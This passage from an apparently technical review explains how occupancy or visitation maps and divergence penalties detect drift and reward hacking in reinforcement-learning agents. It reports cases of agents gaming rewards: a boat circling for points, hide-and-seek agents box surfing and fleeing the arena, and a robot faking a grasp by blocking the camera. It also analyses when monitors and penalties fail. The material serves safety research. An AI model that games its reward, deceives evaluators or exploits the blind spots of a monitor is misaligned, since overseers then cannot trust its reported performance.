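An engineer can track drift by comparing the maps of policies frozen at successive checkpoints. Ecologists make similar comparisons between seasons. *Love thy neighbour*, a study of feral buffalo in northern Australia, measured how much the ranges of the same 11 animals overlapped across three seasonal periods.

That study used the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which Winner, Noonan and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical inference for home range overlap*, define for two densities as

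$$BC(p_1,p_2)=\int\sqrt{p_1(x)\,p_2(x)}\,dx.$$

The Bhattacharyya coefficient of two visitation maps is 1 if the maps are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. It is 0.88 for two bell-shaped maps of the same width whose centres are one standard deviation apart. If the maps are divided into regions, the integral that defines the coefficient becomes a sum over those regions. In an invented example, a robot moves between two safe rooms and one hazard.

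| Checkpoint | Left room | Right room | Hazard | Overlap with previous map | Overlap with first map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% | 1% | – | 1 |
| 2 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| 3 | 80% | 17% | 3% | 0.997 | 0.938 |
| 4 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.998 | 0.926 |

The largest drop in overlap between successive maps comes from a harmless change of room. The robot's time in the hazard then rises from 1 to 5 per cent, while each map remains almost identical to the one before. By the third checkpoint, the robot spends 30 steps in 1,000 in the hazard, over the budget of 25. To detect this drift, an engineer has to plot hazard exposure alongside overlap.

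Small samples also cause false alarms. Winner and colleagues found that the coefficient tends to be too low when there are few independent observations, mainly because random error in the centre of each map looks like movement. By their formula, with 20 independent positions per checkpoint, this error alone lowers the overlap of two identical bell-shaped maps to about 0.975, a bigger drop than the one between the second and third checkpoints above. Their method corrects most of this bias and adds a confidence interval. *Year-round at-sea distribution and trophic resources partitioning between two sympatric Sulids*, a seabird study, randomly reassigned its data to groups 1,000 times to see how much overlap chance alone would produce. An engineer could do the same with robots by shuffling whole episodes between two checkpoints.

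The coefficient also does not measure how far the robot has moved once two maps no longer overlap. *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues, 2024) uses the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability that has to move by the distance it has to travel. The paper treats training as a path through a series of occupancy measures and compares the path's length with the direct route from the first policy to the last. It does this to compare learning algorithms, not to find hazards. It also uses a known limit on how much the return can change for a given distance, but that limit holds only if rewards vary gradually. The cost at a hazard's edge jumps from 0 to 1, so a shift of a few centimetres could take a robot from spending no time in the hazard to spending all its time there.

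### What 300 clean episodes rule out

If a frozen policy completes 300 independent episodes without entering a hazard, its true rate of entry could still be as high as $1-0.05^{1/300}$, or about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The same formula gave a limit of 0.3 per cent for a thousand clean episodes.

For *n* clean trials the limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting more than 30 operations with no deaths. A robot would need about 30,000 clean episodes to lower the limit to 1 in 10,000. A single entry in 300 episodes would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

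The limit applies to the share of episodes in which the robot enters the hazard at least once, not to the share of time it spends there. It also holds only if future layouts come from the same source as the tested ones. Smoothing the positions doesn't give a better limit, because any density it puts in the hazard depends on the bandwidth the analyst chose.

### When a map adds to the count

If the hazards are marked and the log is complete, counting violations directly gives an exact total, and a smoothed map can only make it less accurate. The map is useful when the count is zero or when nobody has marked the hazard.

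Two robots could each complete 300 clean episodes, one without ever coming within a metre of a hazard and the other passing within 5 centimetres of a hazard in 60 of its episodes. The count of clean episodes gives both the same 1 per cent limit, but a map of distance to the nearest hazard's edge would show that the second robot has much less room for error. For fast robots, time may be a better measure than distance. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) uses the number of steps separating the agent from an unsafe state.

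Unmarked hazards are common. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) note in *OopsieVerse* that most simulators do not model damage, so a robot can complete its task by breaking something and still count as successful. They give every object a health score that falls after excessive force, heat, cold or contact with liquid, and provide 32 household tasks for testing robots. The health scores detect harm without anyone marking places on a floor, though someone still has to set each object's tolerances.

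*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a hazard that the robots' software could not detect. The software reported the position of the gripper's tip, but part of one finger sat 12 millimetres lower. In six of seven unsafe episodes, the agent moved the tip to 12 millimetres above a table, and the finger touched the table as the gripper closed. All seven episodes involved self-improved versions of the software, although the original version also grasped objects less often. A violation count based on the reported tip position would have been zero. A map of tip height for each version might have shown the improved ones spending more time at 12 millimetres, giving an engineer a reason to investigate.

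Maps might also give early warning. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) argues that it is more useful to recognise a situation that may become unsafe than one that already is, because the robot still has time to react. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an alarm that goes off when the robot comes within a set distance of a state where an earlier run failed. The method calculates that distance from the spacing of past failures, so that the alarm misses at most a chosen share of new ones. If the robot fails in 20 per cent of runs and the alarm misses at most 10 per cent of failures, at most 2 per cent of all runs fail without warning. The method needs past failures to learn from, so it cannot be used on a robot that has not yet had any.

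Extra signals of danger don't always help. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) added risk signals from a vision-language model to PPO-Lagrangian on a simulated car task and found no detectable improvement. With the signals, 19.8 per cent of test episodes went over budget, compared with 20.8 per cent without them.

No published study seems to have tested whether checkpoint maps warn of trouble sooner than a running count of violations. This would be easy to test in a simulator with marked hazards. Researchers could hide the hazard labels from the map, set an alarm on the map and another on the count with the same false-alarm rate, and record which goes off first as training pushes a robot over its limit on violations.

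## Game agents that circle for points or leave the playing field

Safety Gym's designers knew which places were dangerous and marked them. In specification gaming, designers usually have not foreseen the bad behaviour, so they cannot mark it in advance or count violations. Some of the clearest examples come from games, and game studios already use visitation maps to look for loopholes.

### The boat that circled a lagoon

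OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are meant to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. The researchers assumed the score would still reflect how well a player raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

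DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which pays an agent for steps along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping does not create this kind of loophole if it is potential-based. The designer gives each state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), such as the distance covered along the course, and pays only for changes in it. Without discounting, a loop through states $s_0, s_1,\dots,s_{n-1}$ and back to $s_0$ then earns

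$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\dots+[\Phi(s_0)-\Phi(s_{n-1})]=0.$$

CoastRunners paid for the same targets on every lap, so the boat could go on earning points without ever finishing.

A count of finished races would have exposed this boat more cheaply than any map, provided that someone thought to keep one.

### Revisits and residence time

Ecologists can measure how an animal returns to the same places by drawing a circle of fixed radius around each recorded position and counting how many times the track enters it. They also add up the time the animal spends inside the circle, which *Inferring detailed space use from movement paths* (Kapota, Dolev and Saltz, 2017) calls the residence time.

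Suppose a boat moves one grid cell per step. A racing boat follows a course of 200 cells, while a boat gaming the score goes round a ring of 12 cells, the border of a four-by-four square. The table compares 2,400 steps of each. The circles for the racing boat are centred on a long straight stretch.

| Measure | Racer | Circling boat |
|---|---|---|
| Laps | 12 | 200 |
| Entropy of position | 7.6 bits | 3.6 bits |
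| Visits to a circle of radius 1 cell | 12 | 200 |
| Share of time in that circle | 1.5% | 25% |
| Visits to a circle of radius 5 cells | 12 | 1 |
| Share of time in that circle | 5.5% | 100% |

The entropies are log₂ 200 and log₂ 12 because each boat uses all its cells equally. Low entropy could also mean that a boat is stuck, but a stuck boat would make few visits because it would hardly ever leave a small circle.

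The number of visits depends heavily on the radius. The larger circle contains the whole ring, so the gaming boat never leaves it and its 200 visits become one. An analyst who counted only visits to the larger circle would conclude that the racer was more repetitive. *Environmental Determinants of Foraging Site Revisitation by African Elephants (Loxodonta africana)* tested radii from 100 to 500 metres. With a very small circle, the elephants return to every place only a few times, and with a very large one they return to every place about equally often. The study therefore used 250 metres, the radius at which the number of revisits varied most from place to place.

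They also counted a return only if the elephant had been away for at least 12 hours. *Identifying Space Use at Foraging Arena Scale within the Home Ranges* uses a similar rule for herds of large herbivores, with a 24-hour threshold, so that a trip to drink does not split one stay into two. A rule like this could hide the boat's loop. The boat leaves the small circle for only nine steps per lap, so a minimum absence of ten steps would turn its 200 visits into one.

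The time an agent takes to return is also informative, but some agents are still away when the record ends. Leaving out these absences would make returns look quicker than they are. *Space-Use Patterns of the Asiatic Wild Ass (Equus hemionus)* handles this problem with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

None of these figures proves that an agent is gaming its score, because an agent that races as intended also repeats its track. On a 12-cell oval, it would have exactly the same figures as the circling boat. The analyst needs a comparison, such as a map of human players or a trusted agent on the same course.

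### Surfing on boxes and leaving the arena

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. At each step, hiders earn 1 point if they are all out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker sees any of them. Seekers get the opposite score. The agents can move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. An episode lasts 240 steps. Seekers cannot move for the first 96, and neither team scores during that time.

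In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. When the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, the hiders locked the ramps at the edge of the play area. After 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, hold on to it and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" was possible because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. OpenAI writes that its researchers had not known the environment supported some of the strategies the agents found.

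Baker and colleagues also saw hiders run away from the arena behind a shield of boxes. The game deducts 10 points when an agent goes too far outside an 18-metre square, to keep agents in a reasonable area.

The simplest statistic for an escape is the share of steps an agent spends outside the expected area. A hider that runs off when the seekers start to move and never comes back spends 144 of its 240 steps, or 60 per cent, outside. A designer needs to know only where the game is supposed to take place, because the same boundary detects an escape by any route.

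Box surfing would be hard to see on a map of floor positions, because a seeker inside the shelter could have got there by ramp. Baker and colleagues tracked how far the boxes moved, which rose only slightly when surfing began. A more specific map could record whether a seeker is standing on a box, whether it is holding that box and whether the box is moving. Surfing would then appear as time spent in a combination not seen before. Reward was a poor guide to such changes in behavior. The hiders eventually learned to lock all the boxes before the seekers could use them, but their reward kept falling, probably because small teams often ran out of time.

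### How game studios use visitation maps

Game testers want agents to find loopholes before players do. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 320 agents at the games company Electronic Arts to explore a map 500 metres square, with climbable walls and lifts. The system keeps a list of visited points at least 5 metres apart and counts the visits *N* to each. An agent that reaches a point earns

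$$R=0.5\left(1-\frac{N}{500}\right),$$

so a new point pays about 0.5 and one with 500 visits pays nothing. The agents reached about 90 per cent of the map in 24 hours, whereas agents moving at random reached only the easy parts.

The researchers had planted several faults. They drew a boundary around the play area and saved the path of any agent that crossed it in a new place. One path led through a wall segment from which they had removed the collision box, the invisible shape that makes an object solid. Another showed an unplanned fault, in which agents got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky. The researchers also mapped where episodes ended, because unusually many ended in places where players could get stuck. This map showed all the planted traps and one unplanned gap.

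Another unplanned fault let agents climb a sloping wall to a platform that players were meant to reach by lift. Being on the platform was legitimate, so the researchers found the fault from a graph of the moves agents had made between points.

In *CCPT*, Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022) point out that designers with a coverage map must still work out which paths are faulty. They recorded six expert demonstrations of the intended route to each of four goals. They then trained agents on a mixture of two rewards, one for imitating the demonstrations and one for novelty, and varied the balance between episodes. They measured novelty as the error of a neural network trained to predict the output of a second, fixed network. This error is large in unfamiliar states, so it can replace visit counts when there are too many states to count. The method flags a path as suspicious if it reaches the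 goal through states that are, on average, still unfamiliar at the end of training.

| Training | States visited (millions) | Bugs found | Bugs highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying mixture | 1.91 | 13 | 13 |
| Fixed mixture | 1.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Imitation only | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |
| Novelty only | 2.39 | 10 | 3 |

Agents trained only on novelty visited 25 per cent more states than those trained on the varying mixture, but the method highlighted only three of the ten bugs they found. This is good evidence that knowing the intended behaviour makes a map easier to interpret. However, the researchers planted the bugs themselves, and the published comparison does not include false alarms. The method also needs a separate experiment for each area and can miss bugs far from the demonstrations.

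In *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) found that a team of curious agents explored more of a 3D game than a single agent, and did so faster.

Agents that only explore show what is possible in a game, but not which loopholes earn the most reward. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. In 20 runs with ordinary training, the agents found only two tactics, a snapshot from the left in nine runs and a backhand from the right in eleven. The researchers then trained agents one after another, giving no reward for a shot of the same type as an earlier agent's if it was taken within 2 metres of that agent's usual position. Ten rounds took 14 hours and produced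 ten different tactics. When they first ran the method, six of the tactics it found matched exploits that human testers had discovered in hours-long sessions.

A visitation map that shows no exploit by one trained agent is weak evidence that a game has no loopholes. The agent tends to settle on whichever loophole it finds that earns the most points, and others may appear only after the designers close that one. People still have to judge whether a tactic is an exploit or a legitimate way to play hockey.

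The hockey study also shows how much a map's variables affect what it reveals. Two agents shot from almost the same place but skated there from opposite sides, so they would look nearly identical on a map of shot positions. The researchers had not expected some agents to score without shooting, and this initially caused a bug in their setup.

### The grasp that was only an illusion

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents without a hand-written reward. A person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one, and the system learns a reward function from these choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a failure of this method with a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its gripper in front of the object, blocking the camera's view, which made it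 look to the human judges as if it had taken hold.

A camera shows a point at a position proportional to *x*/*z*, where *x* is the point's distance to the side and *z* is its distance from the camera. Suppose a ball is 10 centimetres to the side and 1 metre away, while the gripper is 8 centimetres to the side and 80 centimetres away. Both have *x*/*z* = 0.1, so they overlap in the image although they are about 20 centimetres apart. A map of their image positions would look the same for a real grasp and a false one, however many clips the analyst collected.

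The three-dimensional distance between the gripper and the object would distinguish the two cases. The gripper's position alone might not, because the object can start in a different place each time. Recording whether the object rises with the gripper would help even more, since a gripper can touch an object without holding it. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene that helped people judge depth.

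A map made only from what the evaluator sees misses whatever the evaluator misses. This is a serious weakness because training rewards the agent for anything the evaluator mistakes for success. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically for human evaluators who see only part of what happens. They call one form *deceptive inflation*, in which an agent's performance looks better than it is.

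Recording every available variable is not a complete solution. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in the hide-and-seek arena with a reward for reaching rarely visited states. The agents moved around and pushed boxes a great deal when a state consisted only of the boxes' floor positions, but much less when it also included the boxes' rotation and speed. Baker and colleagues conclude that, in complex environments, this kind of exploration requires someone to pick out the interesting variables by hand. Monitoring has a similar problem because a change in one important variable can get lost among many irrelevant ones.

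One compromise is to draw many small maps, each with two or three variables from the simulator, but this would increase the number of false alarms. If each of 100 maps has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, we would expect five per check.

### An automatic detector in 15 environments

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports the largest test of automatic detection here, covering 15 environments and five learning algorithms. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes and judged that the agent was gaming its reward in 21.3 per cent of them, or about 459. The detector caught 81.7 per cent of these, and 78.4 per cent of its alarms were correct, which implies about 375 episodes caught, 84 missed and 103 false alarms.

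These results are promising, but a larger share of the detector's alarms would be false where gaming is rare. It raised a false alarm on about 6 per cent of honest episodes. If an agent gamed its reward in 1 per cent of episodes and the detector's error rates stayed the same, only about 12 per cent of alarms would be correct.

It is also unclear which method produced these figures. Shihab and colleagues revised and retitled the paper in January 2026. The current version presents a stress test that changes things an agent could exploit, such as a physics bug, and checks whether the high score depends on them. The 2025 version gives the same two percentages for the same number of labelled episodes, but attributes them to a combination of six detectors for different kinds of gaming. The figures for reinforcement learning may therefore come from the older method.

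That older method needs a well-defined true objective to compare with the proxy reward. In CoastRunners, this could be finishing the race, but developers who had specified that objective could have counted finishes without using the method. A visitation map does not need a true objective, so it is more like the general anomaly detectors in the same study, which look for unusual episodes. The best of these detectors caught 67 per cent of the gaming, and 72 per cent of its alarms were correct.

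The 2025 version also reports that gaming emerged gradually in 67 per cent of cases, suddenly in 24 per cent and intermittently in 9 per cent. Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one could miss the gradual cases, as it could the robot's slow drift into the hazard.

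## Comparing an agent's map with that of a trusted agent

An analyst often needs a standard of comparison to recognise specification gaming, as in the example of the circling boat. The analyst can use the map of a reference policy, a policy that people trust because it imitates human experts or because they have already checked it. If an agent's map differs greatly from the reference map, the agent may have found a loophole or become better at its task.

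### Early detectors compared actions

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulators of road traffic, COVID-19 policy and insulin treatment, and in an Atari game. In one traffic task, the designers want short journeys but reward the average speed of all cars. Small neural networks learned to merge from a ramp onto a highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then never had to slow down, so average speed rose even though everyone on the ramp was stuck. With four of the nine rewards, behaviour changed abruptly like this as the networks grew, so extrapolating from smaller agents would have given little warning of the change.

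Pan and colleagues then tested whether a detector could identify such policies without access to the true reward. They collected 74 policies across five tasks. One of the researchers labelled 38 of them problematic and the rest acceptable, leaving out unclear cases. At regular intervals while an unknown policy acts, the detector measures the distance between that policy's action probabilities and those of a trusted policy in the same state. The anomaly score is either the average of these distances or their range. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which would be 50 per cent if the detector were guessing.

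| Task and flaw in the reward | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the ramp | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of journey time | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost left out | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Neither score works well on every task, and the average is close to guessing for the cars that block the ramp. The samples are also small. The COVID-19 figures come from six problematic and seven acceptable policies, so moving one problematic policy from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the figure by 17 percentage points.

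These detectors compare what two policies would do in the same state, but not how often each policy reaches that state. Once a car is stuck in a jam on the ramp, a trusted policy might also wait, even if it would never have caused the jam.

### Where a proxy stops tracking the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures instead. In their definition of reward hacking, the proxy reward $\tilde R$ has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward *R* over the reference policy's map:

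$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma}\right].$$

Each fraction is a reward minus its average under the reference policy, divided by its standard deviation under the same policy. In ordinary human driving, high average speed goes with short journey times, so speed is a reasonable proxy. People hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so that situation has almost no effect on *r*, and the two rewards can differ there by any amount.

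If the reference policy in the small water grid wades on one trip in five, the correlation between the proxy (points alone) and the true reward (points minus the penalty for wading) is 0.84.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward | Time in water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.24 | 0.19 | 5.7% |
| Always wades | 0.47 | 0 | 47% |
| Always stays dry | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0% |

An agent that maximises the proxy always wades and loses all the true reward, even though the proxy and true rewards are highly correlated. Pan and colleagues also found reward hacking in tasks where the two rewards were strongly and positively correlated.

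### Two measures of divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues consider two ways of measuring how far an agent's map $\mu$ is from the reference map $\nu$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which already appeared as a penalty on action probabilities, and the chi-squared divergence are

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\nu)=\sum_{s,a}\mu\,\log\frac{\mu}{\nu},\qquad \chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\nu)=\sum_{s,a}\mu\left(\frac{\mu}{\nu}-1\right).$$

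The KL and chi-squared divergences both depend on the ratio μ/ν, which is large where the agent goes much more often than the reference policy. KL uses the logarithm of the ratio, while chi-squared uses the ratio itself, so it reacts much more strongly to places the reference policy rarely visits. The table also includes the Bhattacharyya overlap used earlier to compare checkpoints.

| Reference policy's time in the room | KL | Chi-squared | Overlap |
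|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.976 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 9.8 | 0.958 |
| 0.01% | 0.60 | 99.8 | 0.952 |
| 0% | infinite | infinite | 0.949 |

The overlap hardly changes as the reference policy's visits to the room approach zero, while chi-squared rises without limit. This makes chi-squared useful for finding unfamiliar behaviour, but its estimate can depend on a few rare visits in the reference data.

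### A lower bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the reference policy visits every state-action pair that the agent visits, then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

The left side is the agent's gain in true reward over the reference policy, which nobody can measure directly. The right side is its gain in proxy reward minus a penalty for how much its map differs from the reference map. In the proof, the penalty comes from the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, which has variance 1 − *r*² on the reference map. An agent can raise this part by changing how often it visits each state, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the increase to the square-root term.

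We maximise the proxy return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where the penalty weight $\lambda$ is $\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A proxy that tracks the true reward more closely needs a smaller penalty.

The bound often gives no assurance. By the same inequality, the proxy gain, in standard deviations, cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The right side is positive only if the agent achieves more than 80 per cent of this maximum when *r* = 0.6, or more than 95 per cent when *r* = 0.3.

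In the water grid, the threshold is 54 per cent. Always wading raises the proxy by 0.54 standard deviations, but $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 1.94, so the agent achieves only 28 per cent of the possible gain. Under the bound, the true reward can fall by up to 0.60 standard deviations, and the actual fall is 0.48.

A policy can also improve on the reference policy without making the bound positive. Always staying dry is the best policy in the grid, but it earns less proxy reward than the reference policy, so no penalty on divergence would lead an agent to it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for any *r* between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves on the reference in both rewards, yet no policy makes the bound positive.

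### Small changes in action, large changes in the map

Chatbot developers commonly penalise the KL divergence between action probabilities, which they can calculate directly from the two policies. But a small difference in each action can have a large effect over time.

Suppose a robot starts in a safe room and can leave through a one-way door into a hazardous corridor. The reference policy leaves with probability 1 per cent at each step, and a new policy with probability 2 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time in the corridor rises from 50 to 66 per cent. The KL divergence between the action probabilities averages 0.0013 over the run, while the divergence between the two maps is 0.057, about 43 times as large.

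Laidlaw and colleagues show the same effect in the glucose simulator. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference had similar action probabilities, but the patient's glucose was typically far outside the healthy range. They also prove that a penalty on action probabilities cannot give a general guarantee. They construct an environment, for a broad family of such penalties, where the penalised score favours a policy with less true reward than the reference, however steeply the penalty grows.

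For chatbots that give a single reply, comparing maps of prompts and replies gives the same divergence as comparing the probabilities of replies, because the prompt does not depend on the chatbot's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two divergences to differ once language models use tools or hold longer conversations, because a model's actions then affect its later inputs.

### Estimating the divergence without a density map

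Calculating the divergence from two kernel density estimates would rarely work. In the glucose task, the agent sees four hours of readings and insulin doses at five-minute intervals, or 96 numbers. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a neural network, the discriminator, to tell the agent's state-action pairs from those of the reference policy. Its output *d* for each pair minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\log(1+e^{-d})\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log(1+e^{d})\right].$$

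Setting the derivative with respect to *d* to zero at a single pair gives

$$e^{d}=\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

The discriminator thus estimates the ratio of the two maps without estimating either one. For the robot that always wades, the ratio in the water cell is 0.474/0.057, or about 8.2, so *d* should be 2.1. Averaging $e^d-1$ over the agent's visits gives the chi-squared divergence. During training, the method subtracts a multiple of $e^d$ from each reward, so the penalty is largest where the agent goes much more often than the reference policy does. The method alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the agent. Laidlaw and colleagues call it Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, or ORPO.

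An analyst could also use the discriminator as a monitor by listing the states with the highest *d*, although Laidlaw and colleagues did not test this. Exponentiating *d* magnifies its errors, so an output that is too high by 1 makes the ratio 2.7 times too large. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues capped the penalty on each step and dropped the most extreme 1 per cent of values at each end when averaging. In the glucose task, they were able to compare the outputs with the correct ratios and found that they matched well.

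Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the discriminator also needs enough training. The original ORPO gives it only a few updates per round, and the resulting agents sometimes visited states that the reference policy never did, even though the penalty for such visits should have been extremely large. More updates greatly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator flagged no unfamiliar states, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed rare ones. Under their assumptions, the error bound shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

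### Results in four simulators and a language model

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, a small gridworld and a language model. In the glucose task, the proxy was treatment cost and the true reward was health risk, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' version. For the language model, the proxy was a small reward model and the true reward was a much larger one. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method; higher is better. The map penalties in the table compare states and actions together.

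| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Proxy, KL on maps | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as on actions |
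| Proxy, chi-squared on maps | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than the reference policy. The advantage of comparing maps was clearest in the glucose task, where the best map penalty closed 86 per cent of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward, while action penalties closed none of it. In the pandemic task, the best penalty, a KL penalty on states alone, closed only about a fifth of the gap.

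The language-model results compare only KL with chi-squared. Another language model judged the trained chatbots' replies against the reference model's. The trained chatbots' median win rate was 52.8 per cent with chi-squared and 51.5 per cent with KL. One of the five KL runs ended in reward hacking and won only 12 per cent of comparisons.

A developer would probably get worse results than these, because choosing the best weight required knowing the true reward. In the glucose task, the chi-squared map penalty's median result was worse than the reference policy's when the weight was four times smaller or five times larger than the best one. In the traffic task, a weight four times too small allowed reward hacking almost as bad as with no penalty.

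### When no penalty weight works

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) ask whether a suitable weight exists. They compare three policies: a frozen policy, which is safe but stopped learning early and serves as the reference; an intended policy, trained on the true reward; and a gaming policy, trained on the flawed reward that the agent observes.

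Let $J_F$, $J_I$ and $J_G$ be the observed returns of the frozen, intended and gaming policies, and let $D_I$ and $D_G$ be the divergences of the last two from the frozen policy. Each policy's penalised score is $J-\lambda D$. The frozen policy has no divergence from itself, so the intended policy scores higher if $J_I-\lambda D_I>J_F$, or

$$\lambda<\frac{J_I-J_F}{D_I}.$$

It must also beat the gaming policy, which requires $J_I-\lambda D_I>J_G-\lambda D_G$, or $\lambda(D_G-D_I)>J_G-J_I$. If the gaming policy has the larger divergence, dividing by the positive difference gives

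$$\lambda>\frac{J_G-J_I}{D_G-D_I}.$$

Suppose the frozen policy has a return of 10, the intended policy has a return of 14 and a divergence of 2, and the gaming policy has a return of 30 and a divergence of 5. The weight must be below (14 − 10)/2 = 2 and above (30 − 14)/(5 − 2) ≈ 5.3, so no weight works. If the gaming policy's divergence were 15, the lower limit would be 16/13, and any weight between about 1.2 and 2 would work. At a weight of 1.5, the frozen policy would score 10, the intended policy 11 and the gaming policy 7.5.

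When gaming pays more than the intended behaviour, the two conditions together amount to

$$\frac{J_I-J_F}{D_I}>\frac{J_G-J_F}{D_G}.$$

This kind of penalty works only if the intended policy earns more extra reward per unit of divergence than the gaming policy. In the first example, the intended policy earns 2 per unit and the gaming policy earns 4. A loophole that yields a high reward with only a small change in the map will therefore defeat the penalty.

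Opryshko and colleagues checked the conditions in four gridworlds with ten training runs each. They made the policies partly random, either by favouring actions with higher estimated values (softmax) or by taking a random action 5 per cent of the time. The table gives the share of runs in which at least one weight worked.

| Policies | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
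|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no weight worked in any run. The agent should deliver diamonds, which earn 1 point per step, not rocks, which lose 1. But a switch makes each rock appear to earn 10, so the reward from gaming probably outweighs the divergence penalty. Only Absent Supervisor, where punishment depends on whether a supervisor is present, reached a 100 per cent success rate, and only with softmax policies.

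The Tomato Watering result seems to contradict that of Laidlaw and colleagues, who used a version of the same task as their gridworld. With a chi-squared penalty on maps, their agent reached a true reward of 9.17, compared with 5.86 for the reference policy and 8.54 for an agent trained on the true reward. The choice of reference policy may explain the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their reference on the true reward and then added a 10 per cent chance of a random action, so it was already close to the intended behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues trained their reference in a version of the task without the loophole, and it transferred imperfectly.

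The test is also strict, because it considers only three policies. If no weight ranks the intended policy first, a penalised agent may still find another policy that is somewhat better than the reference. Even if a suitable weight exists, training could end at a fourth policy that exploits the reward more mildly.
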